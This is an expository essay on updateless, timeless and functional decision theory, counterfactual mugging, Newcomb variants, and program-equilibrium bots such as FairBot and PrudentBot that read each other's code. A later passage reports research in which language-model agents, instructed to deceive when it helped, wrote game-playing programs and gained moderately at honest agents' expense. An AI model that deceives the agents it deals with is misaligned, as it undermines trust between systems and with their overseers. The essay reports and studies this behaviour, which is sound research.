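An agent who first updates on the result gives tails a probability of 1. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing nothing, so she refuses. Both causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) recommend refusing, because paying neither causes a reward nor is evidence that one is coming. Yet LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both kinds of agent would agree to pay if they could commit early enough. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent has to commit before the predictor examines her. An EDT agent will still commit after the examination, as long as she does not know how the coin landed.

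One-boxers end up visibly richer in Newcomb's problem, but here, among agents who see tails, payers end up $100 poorer than refusers. Payers do better only if the average includes agents who see heads, and Nesov stipulated that no version of the agent collects the $10,000 in a parallel branch of the universe. So the case for paying depends on whether a benefit in a situation that did not occur can justify a real loss.

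A symmetric variant seems to favor paying, but it is more an argument against CDT than an argument for ignoring the coin. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks the agent for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Agents who would pay either way always gain $9,900, and agents who would refuse either way always get nothing. An EDT agent would pay even after updating on the coin, because paying is evidence that she would have paid if it had landed the other way.

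One of Nesov's readers imagined an opposite predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's stakes, paying is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 33 percent. Nesov's defenders replied that the agent knows she is facing Omega. Another reader thought this reply inconsistent, because if she may use her knowledge that Omega has appeared, she should also be allowed to use her knowledge that the coin came up tails. An updateless agent needs a starting point for judging her policies, and the puzzle does not specify one.

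She may also have a reason to pay even if she updates. If Omega predicts by simulating her, she might be the simulation. Suppose she gives this a 50% chance and cares about the real agent's money. Paying is then equally likely to earn $10,000 or cost $100, so its expected value is again $4,950. Under certain conditions, the policy that was best beforehand is provably among those open to a CDT agent who reasons this way. This argument doesn't apply if Omega predicts by some other method.

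### A million in plain view

The same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem if the agent can see into both boxes. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case in which each subject learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars in the other. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars, and 9,900 of those leave the thousand behind. Gibbard and Harper thought that leaving it was absurd. If the wealth of one-boxers were a good reason to take one box in the original problem, it would also be a good reason to leave the thousand here, so they concluded that the argument from wealth was wrong.

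In his 2010 report on timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky called this case the Transparent Newcomb's Problem. An agent who could bind herself in advance would commit to leaving the thousand, and one who could rewrite her own code would adopt a rule that leaves it. He concluded that any reflectively consistent theory must recommend leaving it, and that the choice seems absurd only to people who judge it by the theory they already hold.

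This sets a standard for TDT but does not show that TDT meets it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* states the decision rule as a formula, which compares the agent's possible outputs given "rest of universe". If that includes the million she can see, the million is there whichever output she considers, so she does better by also taking the thousand. Yudkowsky presumably did not intend this reading, since he counted Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves, and the hitchhiker already knows that he has been rescued. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* entry describes TDT's answer to Nesov's problem as apparently undefined.

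Judged in advance, always leaving the thousand is the much better policy. But in Drescher's version of the problem, following this policy means leaving the thousand even when the other box is empty. The predictor errs 1 percent of the time, so one in a hundred agents who follow the policy gets nothing.

Schwarz objected to functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT, on similar grounds. An agent looking at a million dollars knows it is there, but under the theory she must consider what would be in the box if the theory recommended something else. A defender can reply that she is choosing how to respond to a full box, and the predictor filled the box because of that response. Parfit could accept this and still call the act irrational, as he did with the hitchhiker's payment.

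### The world as a program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treated the agent as a program, S, that has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which encodes all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y.

1. It considers what would follow if it returned Y. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y, and the rest of that program's run would depend on it.
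2. It also considers programs that don't call S but contain something logically related to it, such as a different routine that always gives the same answer. Dai called the effects on all these programs the logical consequences of the choice.
3. It treats the physical universe as one of these programs. Since S doesn't know which program the universe is, it has a list of candidates and a utility function over their complete histories.
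4. For each possible Y, it estimates how likely the various histories would be, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this as a formula, which in slightly different notation is:

EU(X, Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a set of histories, one for each candidate program, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce E if S returned Y on input X. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left open how it works. S cannot trace every consequence of its choice, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty, but nobody had one. Dai also left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

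The formula has no separate step in which S revises the probabilities of the candidate programs after seeing X. The candidate programs that never call S with input X, and do not otherwise depend on its answer, add the same amount to the value of every Y, so S can ignore them.

Counterfactual mugging can be written as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin. The agent starts with $100. On the tails run, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S pays. On the heads run, it calls Omega's prediction of what S does after tails and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S pays. If S pays, the final balances are $0 and $10,100, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, both are $100. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, even after S has received the input "tails", because the heads run still depends on how S responds to that input. At these stakes, S should pay as long as Omega's prediction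 is right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

Dai added an example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn from what it observes. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S predicts the probability of red, and a logarithmic rule scores its prediction. The best first prediction is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the best second prediction is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates in the usual way. What S predicts after drawing a red ball affects its score only in the runs where the first ball was red, so it can optimize for those runs alone. Updateless and ordinary reasoning differ only when the response to one observation affects what happens in histories where the agent observes something else.

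Dai first became interested in the approach because of puzzles in which an agent does not know which of several copies she is. In one well-known case, she wakes up without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. A forum member explained in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (November 2010) that she can act as though it were both days until she learns which it is. She needs only the total effect of her choice on every waking at which she would make it, not the probability that it is Monday.

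### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a case that his rule could not handle. Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each chooses A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise neither gets anything.

If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will match its choice, both options are worth nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will do the opposite, both are worth $10, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

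Dai's correction, UDT1.1, has the agent set its input aside and compare complete mappings from inputs to outputs.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The agent picks one of the two best mappings, say the one that gives A for 1 and B for 2, and only then looks up its own number. The other copy runs the same code, so it breaks the tie the same way and chooses B. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a mapping f in place of X and Y, and the agent maximizes Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

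The correction also explains why a player in Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma should abide by a bad roll of the die, since she follows the mapping she would have chosen before rolling. But choosing a mapping requires a far larger search. An agent with only 20 bits of input and two options has more than a million possible inputs, and the number of possible mappings is 2 raised to the number of inputs.

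The two copies in Dai's example had identical code and goals, yet they could not coordinate just by reasoning about how their outputs were correlated. Dai therefore doubted that such reasoning would be enough for agents with different code and goals.

UDT also endorses some policies that game theorists usually rule out. In an example on LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something, retaliating only costs her more, so the threat is empty under standard game theory. Suppose a theft costs her $100, retaliation costs her another $200, and a reputation for retaliating reduces the chance of theft from 50 percent to 2 percent. Her average loss falls from $50 to $6, so if she follows UDT she retaliates when Bob does steal. But this assumes that Bob will respond to her policy. If he steals regardless of threats, retaliating only adds to her losses.

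### A game that rewards the causal agent

In a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai also described a game in which a TDT agent would do better to send a CDT agent in its place. Omega has two TDT programs and invites the agent to submit a third. Omega shows its own programs the submitted code, then pairs programs at random for a single prisoner's dilemma without revealing which opponent each one faces. Each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

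Suppose the agent submits a CDT program. Each TDT program has an even chance of facing the other TDT program, which will make the same choice, or the CDT program, which will defect. Cooperating gives an expected payoff of 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, and defecting gives 1 because every opponent would then defect. So the TDT programs cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6. If the agent submits a TDT program instead, everyone cooperates and it gets 5.

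Dai concluded that even a TDT agent would submit the CDT program. If the agent had to play in person and could rewrite itself, it would switch to a rule that defects in this game, so TDT is not reflectively consistent here. With these payoffs, the TDT programs would cooperate as long as more than a fifth of their possible opponents reasoned as they did, so a great many opponents could free-ride on them.

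Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, regardless of how it reaches the decision. In Dai's game, the TDT programs respond to the kind of program the agent submits. He also suggested that the TDT programs might adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a CDT program. The CDT program would then get a payoff of 1, and the agent would have a reason to submit a TDT program instead. But the agent might first commit to submitting a CDT program whatever the TDT programs do, and Yudkowsky had no account of who gets to commit first.

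Yudkowsky granted that if the members of a small group make choices that match each other's but not everyone else's, they might get away with defecting, because only a few of their possible opponents will defect as a result. But if every small group reasons this way, they all belong to one large group. An agent also can't escape by deliberately making her reasoning unusual, because others who think like her will try the same thing. Yudkowsky was unsure about much of this and wrote that he would not try it in real life.

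### Agents that search for proofs

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, another forum member, replaced Dai's unspecified mathematical intuition with formal proof. In Slepnev's model, the agent A and the world U are both programs that take no input, and the number U returns is the agent's payoff. A has access to the source code of both. It searches all proofs up to some length for statements of the form "if A returns a, then U returns u", and returns the a paired with the highest u it finds.

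For Newcomb's problem, U calls A once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. A can prove that U returns 1,000,000 if A returns "one box", and 1,000 if A returns "two boxes", so it takes one box. U's value is as fixed as the result of an arithmetic calculation, but A still has a well-defined way to work out how that value depends on A's own output.

A's search can mislead it because in logic an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose A can take $5 or $10, and its search finds proofs that taking $5 yields 5 and that taking $10 yields 0. A then takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the statement "if A takes the $10, it gets 0" is true. Forum members called such proofs spurious. They can arise even when the agent's logic is consistent, because under Löb's theorem a statement can be provable because finding the proof would make it true.

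One remedy was to add a rule that if A proves it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately. If A's logic is sound, no such proof can exist, because A would make the conclusion false by taking the action. The rule also excludes the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields 0. A can read in U's code that taking the $10 yields 10, so if it could also prove that taking it yields 0, it could prove that it won't take the $10. For this to work, A has to search more thoroughly for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about payoffs, or it might find the spurious proof without finding the proof that it won't take the $10. Some versions relied on a hypothetical oracle that could determine whether a given statement has a proof.

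These agents gave logical consequence an exact meaning, but only in cases simple enough for proofs. In Dai's game with the numbered copies, copy 1 may be unable to prove anything about its payoff from its own choice alone, in which case the proof search must also cover whole mappings.

### Dai's later doubts

In September 2023 Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists problems that he had tried to solve, or hoped others would solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it dealt with several puzzles at once, and nobody knew then how long the others would stay open.

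Some of the problems arise when UDT is applied to people. UDT assumes that an agent has access to its own source code and can treat its correlation with other agents as a mathematical question, which people cannot do. People also care about themselves in particular. Before someone is copied, she might want each copy to give up $1 whenever that gets the other $2. Afterwards, a copy who cares only about her own money would rather keep the dollar. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is "me", so the theory avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent does not care about itself in particular.

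Another problem is whether an agent should be updateless about mathematics too. Suppose that Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and that the agent has calculated the digit and knows she has lost. To justify paying, she has to evaluate her policy as she would have before she did the calculation. But if she ignores everything she has worked out, she no longer knows enough to evaluate a policy, and nobody has found a principled way to decide how much she should ignore. The question also affects bargaining, where an agent can gain by committing before she has thought about what her opponent will do, because the opponent then has to adapt to her. If both agents try this, each has a reason to commit after less and less thought, and their commitments may be incompatible.

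Some replies to Dai's post described work in progress. One researcher and a colleague were formalizing updatelessness about mathematics using logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. They had run into several of the problems on Dai's list, including the race to commit.

A researcher in another program, infra-Bayesianism, thought that recent progress supported the intuition behind UDT, though not its early formalizations. In that approach, agents begin by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group can guarantee what its members want. When three identical agents of this kind play Dai's game, they all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it may defect while they cooperate, and if all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all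 defect.

The same researcher argued that no decision theory could come out ahead in every such game. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Any sensible agent will swerve to avoid a rock, so the rock does better than the agent. Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory. In his game, a CDT agent seems to have a good reason not to become more like a UDT agent, so he asked on what basis UDT could count as a clear advance.

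## Programs that read each other's source code

The symmetry argument requires each player to assume that the other reasons as she does. Programs that play the game and can read each other's source code can check this assumption. In the 1980s Binmore suggested modeling players as computing machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. He wanted rational players to be able to exploit an opponent's mistakes, and still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But the economist Preston McAfee's 1984 technical report and J. V. Howard's 1988 article on the symmetry argument each described a program for such machines that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector.

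A program can compare the other program's source code with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. It can't store a full copy of its own text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Instead, it contains a template and instructions for rebuilding the full text from it.

### Program equilibrium

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later arrived at the same program and gave the setting its standard definition. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes a game in which people submit programs, and the programs choose the moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player could raise her expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

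Suppose Column submits the copy-recognizing program. If Row submits the same text, both programs cooperate and she gets 3. If she submits anything else, Column's program defects and she gets at most 1. So she has a reason to submit the same text even if she cares only about her own payoff and accepts causal decision theory (CDT). A program that always defects no longer dominates, because Column's move now depends on what she submits. Exchanging code gives each side the kind of knowledge about the other that Nigel Howard's metagames assumed and the original prisoners lacked.

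Mutual defection is also stable, since if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing hers. Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could get by choosing their moves independently, including at random, provided each gets at least as much as she could if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Suppose that, as long as neither program's text has changed, Row's always cooperates and Column's cooperates half the time. Row then averages 1.5 and Column 4. If Row alters her program, Column's will always defect, and Row will get at most 1. Superrationality selects the best outcome in which everyone makes the same move, whereas program equilibrium also allows unequal outcomes and does not select among the possibilities.

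The copy-recognizing program is also fragile. If Row adds a comma to a comment in her program, it behaves as before but no longer matches Column's, and both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but she would have to work out in advance which ones to include. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* extended the idea to a program that recognizes similar programs as well as exact copies.

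### Cooperation by proof

A program could instead predict its opponent's behavior by running the opponent's code. But if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever chooses a move. Barasz and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, avoided this with a program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. If those axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

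Vladimir Slepnev, who also devised the proof-searching agents based on updateless decision theory, showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof. His argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that if a certain statement is provable in the system, then it is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements it can already prove, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove it for every statement, including false ones.

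Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
2. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, both parts are true.
4. The first three steps rely only on the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove step 3.
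5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

There is no infinite regress because neither program runs the other. Each looks for a finite proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists. The argument depends on what the programs do and not on their text, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal systems, provided both systems can prove what the argument requires.

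### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

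With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each program on the left gets the following against each opponent:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for its second test. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that assumption as an axiom. PrudentBot also has to check how the opponent plays against a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this general type cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it checks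 only how the opponent plays against the program itself.

Barasz and colleagues thought that defecting against a harmless cooperator can seem unfair because people imagine the program as a person. They described someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, yet nobody thinks she should spread the virus in return. If the virus could predict her behavior and mutate accordingly, she would have a reason to bargain with it.

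PrudentBot's second test is a rough check of whether the opponent's move depends on the other player's. A hostile programmer could defeat it, for example with a program that rewards only programs that cooperate with defectors. No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write one that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

### Limits on proof and simulation

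FairBot as described so far may search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop. Suppose it gives up and defects if it finds no suitable proof of up to k symbols. The proof that two such programs cooperate then has to refer to this limit and also fit within it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit, and showed that the two programs cooperate if k is large enough.

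Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result in the proof language Lean. They also settled an open question about a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other when k is large, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof uses the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped.

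When the generous program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. The proof starts from the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other. The swap also turns any proof that one program finds into a proof of equal length for the other, so their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates, but the opponent would defect. So both searches fail, and each program makes its default move.

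Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation and found a way to keep programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain ends after an average of 1/ε steps, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

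This carries a small risk of exploitation. An unconditional defector gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε. If ε is 0.05, the average is 1.2, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Programs that defect only some of the time can do better than an unconditional defector, but with these payoffs none averages more than 3 unless ε is above one third.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer interpreted such a chain of simulations as an imaginary repeated game in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). They also showed why the method fails with three players. If each program simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is small, this is almost two, so the simulations multiply.

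### Programs written by language models

Programs have had trouble analyzing unfamiliar opponents in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 open tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Language models offer another way to interpret an opponent's code, but their judgments, unlike proofs, can be wrong.

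In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and any revealing class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled all the names in the code. But this test does not show whether a model can tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one, since both cooperate in all ten rounds against this opponent.

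In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that received the opponent's code and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents could then read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. They repeated this cycle ten times in each of ten runs. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents gained only moderately at the expense of the honest ones. In a simulated population, either honest or deceptive agents could form a stable majority.

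The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, as the agents settled on simple strategies similar to Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code, so the experiment is only weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation in a single game.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini rewrite one player's program after reading the other's. The players quickly reached the best outcome in three small games, including one in which both got 11 if they coordinated well but could lose 30 if they did not. Both players always received the same payoff in these games, so neither could gain by defecting. Their results were much less consistent in a game about collecting food on a grid.

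Glass replaced the programs with short written descriptions of strategies. One player could split 60 units equally or keep them all. A language model read both players' descriptions and made the choice by applying that player's strategy. Pairing each of nine strategies with all nine, including itself, required 81 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made these decisions, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them. The scoring gave each additional unit less value the more a player already had.

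| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators who are not overly generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

Mirror is close to a prose version of FairBot. When two Mirrors meet, it is consistent for both to share or for neither to. The models shared, though no theorem required it. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies Glass included.

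### A causal reason to cooperate

Glass concluded that this setting rewards functional over causal decision theory, since an agent who judged each decision by its causal effects would always take the money. That is true of an agent who makes the decisions one at a time. But an agent who submits a strategy for others to read can expect it to affect how they treat her, so causal decision theory also recommends submitting Mirror rather than Selfish in this tournament.

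The same applies to FairBot. Column's FairBot cooperates if Row also submits FairBot, because it finds a proof that her program will cooperate, and defects if she submits a defector, because it finds no such proof. Row's choice of program causes the difference, so the players do not have to think alike. Superrationality does require the players to reason alike, but it is supposed to work even when they cannot see each other's reasoning and neither choice affects the other.

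Duclaux and colleagues proved that reading code helps only if it reveals what the program will do. Suppose each player can substitute a program that makes any move she likes, without changing the information the other player's program gets about hers. The pure program equilibria then have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof changes one player's program while holding the other's fixed, as Binmore's objection did, so it does not refute superrationality.

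These results support part of logical decision theory (LDT) by showing that "I'll cooperate if you will" can be a precise rule, and that programs with different code can follow it without infinite regress or exploitation. As the forum essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out, this relationship between two choices differs from both simultaneous and sequential play. The results also support the claim that an agent who follows CDT may want to replace her decision rule. A program that applied CDT when it was time to move would defect, and FairBot would then defect against it, so a programmer who followed CDT would rather submit FairBot.

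These results do not show that FairBot is a good general decision theory. FairBot never compares payoffs, so it would cooperate with its copy even in a game where both would do better by defecting. It also does not have to work out what would happen if its own fixed computation gave a different answer, which is the question timeless decision theory left unresolved. Barasz and colleagues did not think they had shown that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because their programs depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of code and perhaps on impossibly long computations.

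The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which each program knows that its opponent is an exact copy, remains in dispute. A program that can read its own code already has its opponent's code, so two FairBots can find the usual proof and cooperate without exchanging anything. But if someone secretly changed one of them to defect, the other would still believe it was facing a copy and cooperate. The defector would get 5, so CDT gives no reason to leave the program unchanged.

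## From timeless to functional and logical decision theory

An agent facing a twin or a predictor, unlike FairBot, has to consider what would happen if its own computation gave a different answer. In the 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to turn the forum's proposals for such agents into a theory that philosophers could assess.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) distinguished two ideas in updateless decision theory (UDT). One is policy selection, in which the agent chooses a complete plan for responding to anything she might observe and then follows it. The other is evaluating each plan by supposing that the agent's algorithm gives a different output everywhere it runs. They credited the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

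They used a blackmail case to show that an agent needs both. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy trading program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a program following causal decision theory (CDT) pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. If the program had chosen a policy before the researcher examined it, it would have chosen to refuse, and the researcher would not have released the virus.

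That remedy fails if the researcher already has a copy of the program's original code and uses it to make the forecast. A causal program treats the copy's behavior as independent of its own, so it finds no benefit in a policy of refusing. It might even give up $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. If a program instead assumes that its copy will act as it does, it accepts the modification. The researcher foresees this and never releases the virus.

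The name "functional decision theory" (FDT) came later. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) presented FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory and announced a paper about it by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. Yudkowsky and Soares published a longer account the same year. Yudkowsky also wrote about these theories on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, where he called the whole family "logical decision theory" (LDT).

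### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares stated FDT in the same form as CDT, using Judea Pearl's diagrams. In slightly simplified notation, the two rules are:

- CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E[V | do(Act = a), x]
- FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

Here V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and x is what the agent has observed. "do" means setting a variable and recalculating everything that depends on it. F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function when its input is x. The arrows in a CDT agent's diagram show only causes, while an FDT agent's diagram also has arrows from the results of computations to events in the world. Changing F(x) therefore changes the FDT agent's act, her twin's act and any accurate prediction of either.

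FDT keeps the central step of timeless decision theory (TDT), which is to vary the output of a computation instead of a physical act. It takes its treatment of observations from UDT. A CDT agent who sees a full box adds that fact to her beliefs, while an FDT agent uses it only to identify which output to vary, namely her response to a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which she chooses a whole policy, as in Dai's corrected UDT, but their paper uses single acts for simplicity. The choice between policies and single acts matters in games like Dai's, where two numbered copies have to choose differently.

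This treatment of observations settles what TDT left unclear about Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. When an FDT agent compares possible responses to seeing a full box, she treats the predictor's forecast as changing with her response. She therefore leaves the thousand dollars, even though she can see the million.

FDT differs from TDT mainly in taking as given the diagram of logical dependencies, which Yudkowsky had not managed to formalize. Given the diagram, an FDT agent's calculation is as mechanical as a CDT agent's, but the theory does not explain how to draw the diagram.

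### Two kinds of blackmail

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases separates FDT from both older theories. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program then sends the agent a letter, which the agent has now received.

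A CDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) does the same, because she already knows that the program is running. An FDT agent compares two ways her decision function could respond to the letter. If her function's response is to pay, the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000. If the response is to refuse, the blackmailer starts the program only by mistake. When mistakes happen 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses, even after she has received the letter and refusing means losing $1,000,000.

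She pays if the error rate is above 0.1 percent. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as a rate at which she would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11.) Under FDT, agents should therefore resist only threats from people who predict them well enough.

In a second kind of blackmail, paying is evidence of good news but doesn't cause it. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a trading program that assigns a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay if sent a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message in only two cases: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

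An EDT program that receives the message calculates that there will be no scandal if it pays and a scandal if it refuses. Losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so it pays, even though paying has no influence on the scandal. Programs that pay lose about $100.2 million on average, and programs that refuse lose $0.6 million. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing. The tickle defense doesn't help the EDT program, because the correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending messages and not from an inclination that the program could detect in itself.

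This case is weaker evidence for FDT than it seems. An EDT program that chose its policy before any message arrived would also refuse, because its choice of policy would give it no evidence about the scandal. The mistake may therefore be updating on the message before choosing.

### Death in Damascus

CDT has trouble with a different case, which Gibbard and Harper made well known in 1978. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) uses a version in which Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, who is never wrong, predicted yesterday where she would be and has to go there. She values her life at $1,000 and will survive only if she and Death are in different cities.

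A CDT agent who is sure she will stay expects Death in Damascus. She holds his location fixed and concludes she should flee. But once she is sure she will flee, she expects him in Aleppo and concludes she should stay. LessWrong's *Death in Damascus* notes that the problem can send some decision theories into an infinite loop. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, has the agent revise her beliefs until the two options look equally good, which happens when she is 50.05 percent confident she will stay. She may then do either.

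An FDT agent sees that Death's prediction would be different if her decision were different. She will die wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the dollar. An EDT agent stays too.

In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free and the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it to choose a city gives her an even chance of survival. A CDT agent won't buy it. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so one of the two cities always seems to offer at least a 50 percent chance of survival without paying. Yet she also believes that she will certainly die if she chooses without the coin.

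The problem there might be specific to Joyce's version of CDT, so Levinstein and Soares added a case that applies to any standard version. The agent can now also climb Mount Olympus. Going to either city is worth $1,000 to her if Death is elsewhere and nothing if he is there. Climbing Olympus is worth $500 after its cost if Death is there, because she gets to talk to the gods, and −$1 if he is elsewhere, even though she survives.

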